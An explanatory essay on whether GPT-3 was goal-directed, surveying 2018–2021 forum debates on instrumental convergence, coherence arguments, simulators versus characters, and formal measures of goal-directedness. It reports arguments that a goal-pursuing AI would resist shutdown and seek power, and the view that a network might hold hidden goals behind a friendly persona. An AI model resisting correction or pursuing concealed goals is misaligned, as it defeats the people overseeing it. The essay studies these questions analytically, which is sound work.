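# Was GPT-3 goal-directed? How forum researchers tested the question in 2020 and 2021

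## GPT-3 and the question of whether it had goals

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The American AI company OpenAI presented it in May 2020. OpenAI had trained it only for prediction, but it could also translate between languages, answer trivia questions and write short news articles that readers found hard to tell from human work. In 2020 and 2021, writers on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, asked whether such a system had goals. Much of the case for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI concerned systems that pursue goals, and GPT-3 did not obviously pursue any.

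Forum researchers called a system goal-directed if it acted to bring about some goal. Most treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and they did not generally agree on a definition. The concept is still "in need of formalization", according to LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page, last revised in December 2024. The 2025 paper *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* identifies conceptual and technical problems with detecting goals in AI systems, whether the tests examine behaviour or internal workings.

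### How GPT-3 produced text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens (the prompt), GPT-3 estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Earlier language models of comparable design had at most a tenth as many parameters. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words.

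Training ran over 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from a second, more selective collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. At each position in a text the network made its forecast, and the training procedure compared the forecast with the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, at that position was

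loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave the actual token a probability of one half, and 4.61 if it gave it a probability of one hundredth. Training repeatedly adjusted the parameters to lower the average loss, which is called the training objective. This objective has no term for whether a text is true, whether it helps anyone, or what happens after someone reads it. It also weights all tokens equally, which Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation because some words matter far more than others.

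To turn the network's forecasts into text, a short program outside the network draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce many different continuations. When Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for social bias, they generated 800 continuations of each prompt and counted the words that appeared. For multiple-choice questions, they usually generated no text and instead chose the answer to which the network gave the highest probability.

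GPT-3 looked like more than a text predictor because a prompt could set it a task. LAMBADA, a standard test, requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a language model assigns some probability to words that would continue the sentence rather than end it. GPT-3 got 76.2% right when given only the passage. When the researchers recast the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put several completed examples in the prompt, the figure rose to 86.4%, with no change to the model's parameters. To an observer, GPT-3 seemed to have understood what someone wanted and set about doing it, though each step was still a prediction of the next token.

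The GPT-3 of the 2020 paper was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had not trained it further to follow instructions or to earn reward. Brown and colleagues mentioned goals once, in their section on limitations. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just ...", and named reinforcement learning (training by reward) as one promising addition. So OpenAI's own researchers classed GPT-3 as a predictor, but they did so in passing while discussing how to specify tasks, and had not looked inside the network for goals.

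### Why goals mattered to the argument about risk

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2019) recalled entering the field of AI safety with the idea that the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Shah traced this idea to an assumption, common in writing on AI risk though often unstated, that a superintelligent system must be maximizing some utility function over the long-term future.

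Given this assumption, the argument for catastrophe is short. If engineers build a very capable system whose goal differs slightly from what people want, the system will find the most effective way to reach that goal, which can be very bad by human standards. People would then want to correct the system or switch it off, but it would have a reason to prevent them, because it would be unlikely to reach its goal once switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

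The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples include self-preservation, acquiring resources, developing technology and self-improvement. These are called instrumental goals because a system pursues them as means to something else. The thesis implies that a harmless final goal is little reassurance, because power would still help a system achieve it.

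Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published a long report on these arguments in September 2020. He argued that Bostrom's thesis implies danger only if a system's final goals are large enough in scale for power to be worth having, and if the system works out the instrumental goals and pursues them even where they lead to extreme outcomes. Ngo thought it unclear whether advanced AI would meet these conditions. He considered humans a poor guide because evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, and it is hard to tell how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about long-range plans. He could also imagine "tool" systems that carry out instructions well with no goals of their own, much as a calculator does sums without wanting to.

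Ngo also allowed that AI systems might want power for its own sake, or that people might give it to them. A finding that GPT-3 or its successors had no goals would therefore weaken the best-known argument for catastrophe, but people could still give such systems too much power.

### What training selects for and what a system wants

Ngo's report distinguishes a system's design objectives, the things that designers or a selection process made it good at, from the goals that the system itself wants to achieve. Predicting the next token, the obvious candidate for GPT-3's goal, was a design objective, and that doesn't establish that GPT-3 itself wanted to do it.

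Insects were one of Ngo's examples of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". Evolution gave them instincts that sustain elaborate societies, and no ant needs to understand the colony or want it to thrive. Ngo thought the phrase also fitted image classifiers and, probably, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems that had learned to play video games at a very high level. Their skill at winning did not show that they understood what winning was or how their moves contributed to it.

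Applying the distinction to GPT-3 goes slightly beyond those examples. GPT-3's documented design objective was low average loss on a large body of text, but that does not settle whether the trained network had any goals. A network can predict tokens well without representing its loss. It could also, in principle, have acquired a goal during training that happened to accompany good predictions. Some writers argued that training on prediction alone makes such a goal unlikely, and Ngo could imagine language models becoming far more capable without having goals, but these views require an argument about how training shapes networks.

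### The discussion from 2018 to 2021

The debate about goals began before GPT-3. Shah brought it to a wide readership with four posts, two in December 2018 and two in January 2019. He argued that the logic of rational choice does not require an intelligent system to have goals, although he expected economic pressure to push developers towards building systems that do, and he urged researchers to look for alternatives. The reception was mixed. In the comments on the last post, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, objected that systems with goals come with an existing body of theory and with economic efficiency "for free". He was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, a page of notes on the debate, lists it among the "big discussions" in AI safety between 2018 and 2020.

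GPT-3 arrived in the middle of this. According to *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on gwern.net, OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 without a blog post, and researchers showed remarkably little interest. By the summer, people were arguing about GPT-3 in many places. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* discussed consciousness, understanding and whether producing speech amounts to communicating. Forum users more often discussed goals.

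The plainest version of the question came in a LessWrong thread that summer, *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*. The poster had followed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, only from a distance. They saw a striking gap between researchers' discussions of an AI's goals, utility function and ability to deceive, and GPT-3, which was a huge model for predicting text. They asked whether anyone could interpret such systems as having goals or intentions at all.

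One commenter replied that much of the work did apply, because GPT-3 was too stupid for the alarming behaviours and the field's purpose was to prepare for systems that would be smart enough. Another commenter doubted this whole way of speaking, and offered a deliberately silly comparison in which someone warns that a graphing calculator has a reason to murder its owner so that it can go on multiplying numbers, and that only its stupidity keeps the owner alive. The warning is plainly mistaken, and the commenter suspected that words like "goals" and "stupidity" were responsible. Talk about GPT-3 might contain the same mistake in a less obvious form.

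The commenter replied that engineers know what a calculator does because they programmed its calculations directly, whereas all anyone knew about GPT-3 was that training had reinforced a neural network for correct predictions and penalized it for wrong ones. GPT-3 might have goals or a model of the world, or it might acquire them at a larger size. The commenter was fairly confident that a model of the world would eventually appear, but rather uncertain about goals. This is a good answer to the calculator comparison, but not knowing how a network works is only a reason not to rule goals out, not a reason to think GPT-3 had any.

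A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum drew a more hopeful lesson in *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*. The paperclip maximizer is a stock example of a powerful AI that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal because it has no good model of human psychology, intent and ethics. The contributor took GPT-3 and the work behind it as a strong sign that such disasters are not particularly hard to avoid. But the example depends on the AI's goal as well as its poor grasp of what people mean, and a network trained on human writing is most directly relevant to whether an AI can grasp what people mean.

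Ngo's report followed in September 2020. By then Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, was well into a series of posts on what goal-directedness is. He had asked in an earlier post whether the term just meant a certain kind of reinforcement learning, and from June 2020 he argued, among other things, that a system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. Michele Campolo contributed a companion post on goals and short descriptions. Shimi explained the reasons for the project in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* on 9 November 2020. One reason was that people who supervise an AI during training would like to check it for goals, but they cannot check for a property that nobody has clearly defined. Shimi, Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review on 18 January 2021, and Shimi continued to post about goal-directedness until August of that year.

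### Five tests for a definition

The 2021 review is the main survey of this literature. Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected the intuitions that recurred in it, from philosophy and neuroscience as well as AI safety, and turned them into five tests:

- What counts as a goal: the possible goals must be a narrower set than all utility functions, or something other than utility functions.
- Explainability: the more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation in terms of goals should predict it, compared with a mechanical one.
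- Generalization: the more goal-directed a system is, the more it should adapt its behaviour when its environment changes.
- Far-sightedness: the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
- Competence: a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but efficiency in pursuing it should rise with goal-directedness.

The three researchers used these tests to grade four proposed definitions of goal-directedness: Dennett's idea that a system has goals when assigning it beliefs and desires is the best way to predict it, a version of that idea in terms of utility functions, a list of six traits from Ngo's report, and a mathematical measure by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. They did not grade any machine. The review uses a thermostat, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked by spotting keywords, as illustrations. It does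 not mention GPT-3, although OpenAI had presented it eight months earlier. When a newsletter summarized the tests as properties that a goal-directed system should have, Shimi objected that he and his colleagues had only extracted them from the literature, so that anyone who proposed a definition would have to discuss them.

The tests judge definitions, so applying them to GPT-3 means turning them into questions about the system. A definition passes the test of generalization if it ranks adaptable systems above rigid ones. The corresponding question is how far GPT-3's behaviour adapted when circumstances changed, and towards what end. Answering it requires deciding what counts as GPT-3's behaviour. The network produced a list of probabilities, the sampling program turned many such lists into a text, and the text often portrayed somebody who wanted something.

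## The network, the sampling loop and the character

Suppose someone gives GPT-3 the opening of a story. Dale sells used cars and needs one more sale before the end of the month. A couple have looked at a hatchback and are walking back to the street. Dale hurries after them, and the prompt breaks off as he starts to speak. In a likely continuation he offers a discount, asks what it would take for them to drive the car home today, and perhaps invents another buyer. Dale plainly has a goal. Whether GPT-3 has one depends on what "GPT-3" refers to, and there are four candidates:

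- the network, which computes one forecast of the next token
- the sampling loop, which runs the network repeatedly to write a whole text
- the character, a speaker or agent whom the text portrays, here Dale
- the training process, which had finished before anyone wrote the prompt

### What a goal would be in each case

Dale's goal is the easiest to identify because readers work it out the same way they would with a real salesman. If the couple complain about the price, he lowers it, and if they want a night to think, he finds a reason for them to hurry.

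A small calculation separates his goal from anything the network might have. Imagine a point in the story where only two next words are possible, "stayed" and "left", and suppose that in stories like this one the couple stay 70% of the time. If the network shared Dale's goal, it would have a reason to give "stayed" more than 0.7, because the loop would then draw that word more often and Dale would make more sales. But a forecast of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of

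0.7 × (−log 0.7) + 0.3 × (−log 0.3) ≈ 0.61

and a forecast of 0.95 and 0.05, which favours Dale, has an average loss of 0.93. No forecast does better than 0.61, so training pushes the network towards the true frequency whether or not that suits Dale. A goal of the network's own might show up as forecasts that leaned, over many different prompts, towards some outcome and away from the evidence. If the goal were accurate prediction itself, though, the forecasts would look just like those of a network with no goal at all.

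The sampling loop produces whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loop would have a goal if its texts kept reaching the same outcome despite interference. To test this, one could stop the story, insert a sentence in which the couple drive off, and restart the loop. If Dale then phones them that evening, he is still pursuing his own goal. The goal would belong to the loop only if stories about other people also kept ending in car sales.

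A goal of the training process would be what Ngo called a design objective. In this case it would be a low loss, and the trained network need not share it. A reader commenting on Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the first of his four posts, discussed a table that lists a move for every position in noughts and crosses. The reader suggested that creating such a table takes goal-directed behaviour, even if the table itself has no aim. Shah agreed that some goal determines the table's moves, and added that this goal does not have to be inside the AI system.

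Changing one sentence of the prompt can reverse Dale's goal, even though the network stays the same. In the new version, Dale learned this morning that the hatchback's brakes are failing, and his manager is watching from the office to make sure he sells it anyway. In a likely continuation, Dale goes through the motions of a pitch while trying to send the couple home without the car. Goals also conflict within a single story. The network predicts the couple's lines as well as Dale's, and in a comic story it may predict that he fails however hard he tries.

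In the summer of 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not seem to have goals beyond completing text, and compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He thought those agents might be the ones to assess for agency and consciousness.

### Shah's exclusion of borrowed goals

Shah had dealt with a similar case before GPT-3 existed. His post started from the intuition that a system is goal-directed if it searches over possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure. He then excluded agents that show goal-directed behaviour "because they are looking at some other agent".

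Shah explained this with the example of an AI assistant that pursues goal X while he does and switches to goal Y when he does. He thought such an assistant was directed at whatever he wanted, not at X, even while it pursued X, and he expected it to lack some of the instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, that a system pursuing X for its own sake would have.

A commenter pointed out that a person with a goal will act on it in situations that an imitator has never encountered, and could not see how a system could predict those actions without doing the same sort of computation as the person. If the couple raise an objection that no salesman in the training data ever faced, GPT-3 may have to work out what would rescue the sale to predict Dale's reply well.

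Another commenter asked whether Shah meant the trained network alone or a larger system in which training continues while the person acts. Shah meant the larger system. He agreed that a network trained on someone pursuing X, and not trained further, would probably keep pursuing X after the person switched to Y.

Under that explanation, the exclusion does not obviously cover GPT-3, because its parameters no longer changed when people used it. But changing the prompt can have some of the same effect as continued training in Shah's example. One new sentence was enough to reverse Dale's goal, so it would be odd to call the network directed at selling cars. The exclusion is therefore a reason to discount goals that come and go with the prompt, but not a goal that stayed fixed across all prompts, if the network had one.

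Another comment suggests a way to tell whether a system has its own goals or is imitating someone else's. As people become more capable, they get better at achieving their own aims, whereas a more capable imitator is only supposed to get better at imitating the same person. By this test, a better network would make Dale a more convincing car salesman but not a more successful one, and he would lose sales the way real salesmen do.

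Readers also disputed the exclusion itself. One asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal, and thought that Shah was adjusting a natural definition to get the answer he wanted. Shah came to agree and said he would no longer call such systems "not goal-directed", though he still thought the difference, which is about where a goal comes from, was important. Elsewhere he placed imitation in an unclear middle region between systems that maximize a known utility function and systems that maximize no simple one.

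### Simulators and agent models

The forums got a standard vocabulary for these distinctions in September 2022, two years after GPT-3, when the pseudonymous writer janus published an essay called "Simulators". It calls a network like GPT-3 a simulator, and the people and things in the text it generates simulacra. Its main comparison is with the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, although a wrong answer is still the student's mistake. In the same way, the wish to sell is Dale's, and the network is the rule by which his story unfolds.

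The essay also states janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power. The same model could therefore simulate Dale as honest, ruthless or incompetent.

Some users preferred to think of GPT-3 as an agent that wanted only to play roles, which would mean the network had a goal. Janus objected that this view leads to dubious expectations. Such an agent should want text to be easy to predict, steer towards predictable text when it could, and resist anything that would stop it from predicting. Janus had seen no evidence of a role-player behind the roles and considered it an unnecessary hypothesis.

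In December 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas made a similar distinction in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which included a small experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia written by authors who disagree. A third of them believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 documents, each with ten statements by a single author whose type the document did not reveal, and trained a small language model on them.

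Most of the model's own documents were internally consistent, with 31% fitting an author of type A and 33% an author of type B. The other 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Andreas could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a document. When he set that state by hand to the average for type A, the model produced type-A statements 89% of the time. He concluded that the model as a whole was clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since its documents contradicted each other. Beliefs existed only for the individual author the model was representing at the time.

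Andreas also drew on work with ordinary text, since real authors do not write lists of random facts. In 2017 researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of what the network wrote. In another study, models answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The Professor Smith prompt had roughly the effect that the sentence about the brakes has on Dale, though 42% of the questions still did not get a truthful answer.

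Andreas argued from such results that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of what a speaker believes and wants, and that these representations influence the text. He thought them a useful starting point for building agents, but stressed that the experiments had found only limited aspects of belief and intention. The results are some evidence that the network represents Dale's goal internally. But a network can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can understand a thief's motives without wanting to steal.

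### Whether predictors simulate anything

"Simulators" drew a persistent objection in its comments. A critical review took up an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the field, that language models are predictors, not imitators. A perfect simulation of the Earth would predict every document on the internet, but it would take an enormous amount of computation, and language models do nothing like it.

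The reviewer's best example was a web page that gives a hash followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash, and put the hash first. A network that reads from left to right cannot predict the text by following the same steps, because the first step requires the text it has to predict. The reviewer expected much of what networks do to be problem-solving of this kind, with no counterpart in any writer's mind.

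Defenders replied that the essay made almost no claim about the network's internal workings. They read the text as the simulated world, which each new token moves forward by one step. The reviewer doubted that the word "simulator" was very informative, since AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, also steps through possible futures. One defender answered that AlphaZero can't take the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue like Carlsen. A language model can continue in the manner of whoever began the text, and the word "simulator" describes that ability well.

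The objection does not affect the distinction between Dale and the network. It does count against inferring that the network contains only portrayals of people because the text portrays people. If some of the network's computation belongs to no character, calling the network a simulator does not establish what that computation is for. One commenter thought it safer to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because calling it a simulator suggests that it will never do anything else.

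### Models trained to keep one character

All of this fits GPT-3 best because it was a base model, with no character of its own. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models as mixtures of the many speakers in their training text, and notes that a long life story in the prompt is one way to hold such a model to a single speaker. Developers now usually get a more lasting effect by rewarding a consistent voice in post-training, the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. According to the same paper, the model then loses its natural flexibility to take on whatever personality the context implies.

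Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the Assistant produced by post-training is still a character, distinct from the network. On their account, the network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training refines one of them into the Assistant. They report that strengthening the internal features that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human writing makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. One of Anthropic's Claude models, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which is a strange claim for software but would be natural for a character drawn from human shopkeepers.

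Such a character can have goals that nobody chose for it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

Philosophers have meanwhile reconsidered which of the candidates could have a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that the simulator picture underplayed the importance of personas. They defend three candidates, two based on personas and one close to the sampling loop, which is the model as it runs through a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that only the transcript and the unchanging parameters connect one forecast to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each forecast also draws on the network's earlier internal computations. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the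 forecast at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. These links give the loop no hidden memory, because a computer could rebuild them all from the transcript and the parameters, but they let a plan or an intention represented at one token influence the next.

The distinction between network and character still exists for these later models, but it is less reassuring. Dale's goal disappeared when one sentence of the prompt changed. A goal that belongs to the Assistant would appear in most conversations, because post-training aims to make the character consistent, although some prompts can still change a model's behaviour radically. Shah discounted borrowed goals because they change when someone else's goal does, and that reason applies poorly to a goal that persists across conversations.

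Marks and colleagues also leave open whether anything in such a system besides the Assistant could have goals. One view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The opposing view, which its supporters illustrate with a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask, is that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them.

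## Coherence and utility functions

An older argument seemed to show that capable systems would have goals, regardless of which characters they portrayed or how they worked internally. According to this argument, a sufficiently intelligent system will make consistent choices, and a system that makes consistent choices behaves as if it maximizes a utility function. If maximizing a utility function were enough for having a goal, any sufficiently capable successor to GPT-3 would have one.

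### From consistent choices to a utility function

Suppose an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, and if its preferences stay the same, it will do so again. Yudkowsky used this kind of example to argue that strong optimization should remove inconsistent preferences, because they lead to plainly wasteful behaviour.

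The best-known formal result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The theorem requires four things of an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
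- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of C.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the lottery with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Shah described the theorem as a way to summarize choices compactly. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, and an agent bound by no conditions could choose either way in each pair. If its choices are transitive, a single ranking of the hundred outcomes reproduces all of them. If it also meets the other conditions, a hundred numbers reproduce its choices among infinitely many lotteries as well.

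The further claim in the argument about AI is that people should not expect to find an inconsistency in a system much more intelligent than they are, because the system could have found and corrected it first. The system would therefore look to them like an expected utility maximizer, the kind of system that the argument for catastrophe is about.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In the second of his four posts, Shah objected that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any policy that chooses a definite action after each possible history, there is a function that gives 1 to that action after that history and 0 to any other action. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. Shah's examples included a robot that only twitches. It counts as a perfect maximizer, and nobody can exploit it, but it does not seem to have a goal.

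The construction is older than GPT-3, but it is easy to extend. The sampling loop has a setting called temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At temperature zero the loop always takes the most probable token, so each prompt x leads to a single text, T(x). Now define

U(x, y) = 1 if y = T(x), and 0 for every other text y

GPT-3 at temperature zero maximizes U. If it continues the car-lot story with Dale offering a discount, U assigns 1 to that exact continuation and 0 to all others, including those in which he makes the sale. A broken copy of GPT-3 that answered every prompt with a row of commas would also maximize its own version of U.

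At higher temperatures the same prompt can lead to different texts, so this function no longer fits. A function that gives every text the same value does fit, because a system indifferent among all texts loses nothing by choosing at random.

GPT-3 therefore maximizes some utility function, but it would do so whether or not it had a goal. Shah claimed only that the theorem gives no reason to expect goal-directed systems. He still thought that a system maximizing an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

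A commenter later objected that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. The commenter argued that training that scores a system on later outcomes penalizes going in circles, so a preference for circular histories would not survive. Another commenter replied that this adds a premise the theorem lacks, that the system cares about outcomes, but agreed that training might well make it true. The premise is harder to defend for GPT-3, because its training never scored what happened after a prediction.

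### What counts as an outcome

Ngo took up the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment, but the argument about AI concerns behaviour observed over time. Connecting the two requires deciding what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the universe, the traveller who spent $150 is coherent, because it may value histories in which it travels in a circle. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one instant, the trip looks incoherent, because the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco and kept the money.

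Ngo found that snapshots exclude some reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years, and a single snapshot may not contain enough information to show whether that happened. Snapshots also never repeat exactly. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so it has not paid to return to the same state. Anyone who calls the trip incoherent has to decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem determines which differences can be ignored.

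Ngo concluded that coherence is meaningful only once people have limited the description of outcomes to the features they consider important. He thought it better to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective. He later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, although he stood by his overall argument.

The 2021 review's test for definitions of a goal grew out of this exchange. A definition fails the test if it accepts every utility function. One stricter approach was Shah's suggestion about simple, explicitly represented functions. Another writer instead required that a system's available actions systematically affect its expected utility, and a reader called Ronny, in a *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, required utility maximization to be the best explanation of the behaviour. Ngo's 2020 report dropped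 utility functions and described goals in terms of the system's own concepts.

These restrictions aim to exclude functions like the trivial one for GPT-3, which only records what GPT-3 does. "Forecast the next token accurately" is harder to classify. It is short and describes success without listing the forecasts. But Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to count, and he admitted that he could not state the difference in theory. Accurate forecasting resembles the letter-A rule because both concern the system's own output, though success at forecasting also depends on what the writer of the text put next.

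### Coherence as a pressure

The researcher Katja Grace defended a weaker version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, a point that AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts. But she thought the important question was which behaviour coherence makes more likely.

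Grace argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, which an observer can't infer from its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the program really prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and has weighed these inconsistently, it is spending an extra dollar a week on morning classes that its user can't attend. It then has a reason, by its own standards, to change.

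Designers and competitors can create similar pressure from outside. Grace guessed that systems under such pressure would stay much the same but have fewer internal conflicts, and so would pursue their aims more effectively. She thought they would rarely turn into something like Shah's twitching robot. She did not know how strong the pressure was, and noted that it had not made humans coherent. She also conceded that the arguments do not obviously apply to something without preferences.

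That concession leaves the question about GPT-3 open, because whether the network had preferences is the point in dispute. If it had any, it could not have revised them in use, because its parameters were fixed. Training pushed it towards accurate predictions, which sometimes meant predicting incoherence. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people persistently violate expected utility theory. A network that predicts people well should predict those inconsistent answers. Training would therefore tend to make Dale about as coherent as the salesmen in the training data.

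### Forecasts and sampled text

A utility function is more informative if someone specifies it in advance and the behaviour could have failed to fit it. Two natural candidates for GPT-3 are accurate forecasts and correct guesses. The forum posts did not compare them, but simple arithmetic shows that the network and the sampling loop give different results.

Take again the sentence in which the couple "stayed" with probability 0.7 and "left" with probability 0.3. The log score of a forecast is its loss with the sign reversed, so the honest forecast, which has the lowest average loss, also has the highest expected log score. If the network gives "stayed" a probability of q, its expected log score is

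0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = 0.7. The honest forecast of 0.7 scores about −0.61. A forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about −0.76, because it loses more when the couple leave than it gains when they stay. A network that outputs 0.7 therefore behaves as a maximizer of log score would.

Now let the loop draw a word from the honest forecast, and count a hit when the draw matches the word in the original story. The probability of a hit is

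0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Always writing "stayed" would score a hit 70% of the time, so the sampled text does not fit a system that maximizes hits. Giving the two words other values does not explain the text much better, because a maximizer of expected utility has no reason to mix two options unless it values them equally, and in that case a 70–30 split is no better than any other.

At temperature zero, the loop always writes "stayed", which is what a maximizer of hits would choose. The temperature setting changes the loop, a short program outside the network, but not the network's forecast, so whether the text looks like a maximizer's work depends on a setting the user chooses.

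The forecasts fit their utility function at any temperature. But this is weak evidence that the network had accuracy as a goal, because training adjusted the parameters to improve that same score.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy found a way to discount trivial utility functions by counting how many bits it takes to describe them. Her definition has these parts:

- π is the policy in question, and π′ stands for any policy that someone might compare with it.
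- U is a utility function.
- ζ is a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about how the world works and responds to actions, before any evidence comes in.
- ζ0 is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs.
- K is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something.
- D_KL(ζ0||ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ is from ζ0. It is zero if they are the same.
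- g is the amount of goal-directed intelligence.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some pair of U and ζ for which

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + K(U) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. Roughly, the goal and the beliefs must be short to describe, while any policy that serves the goal as well as π does must be long.

The policy π does exactly as well as itself, so the inequality has to hold when π′ = π. Rearranging it gives

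g ≤ K(π) − D_KL(ζ0||ζ) − K(U)

For any choice of goal and beliefs, then, g cannot be more than what remains of the policy's length after subtracting theirs.

Suppose that π takes 1,200 bits to describe, but the simplest policy that does at least as well takes 1,000. If the prior takes 200 bits and the utility function 50, then g = 1,000 − 200 − 50 = 750. The bound from π alone is 950, which is higher because π uses 200 more bits than are needed to do as well on this goal.

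The trivial utility function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. A program for this function has to contain a full description of π, so it also takes about 1,200 bits. Even if the prior is ζ0, which adds no bits, g is at most about 1,200 − 1,200 = 0. Every policy still maximizes some utility function, but a function that merely encodes the policy does not make the policy goal-directed under this definition. The 2021 review lists Kosoy's definition as one of the two most promising it examined.

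Kosoy stated the definition for agents in reinforcement learning. Extending it to GPT-3 requires choosing a goal and beliefs, and no choice is obviously right. One option is to treat the network's forecasts as the policy and the log score as the utility function U, adjusted to stay between fixed limits as Kosoy's definition requires. This utility function takes few bits to describe, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing the prior.

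The Solomonoff prior takes no extra bits to specify, but it covers so many possible worlds that knowing English improves average performance very little. A short general-purpose program for finding patterns might do as well as GPT-3 on average, which would make g small. Under a prior that already encodes how people write, matching GPT-3 may take a very long program, but a short program could also compute good forecasts directly from the prior. If specifying the prior takes as many bits as the knowledge it contains, subtracting those bits leaves little or nothing for g.

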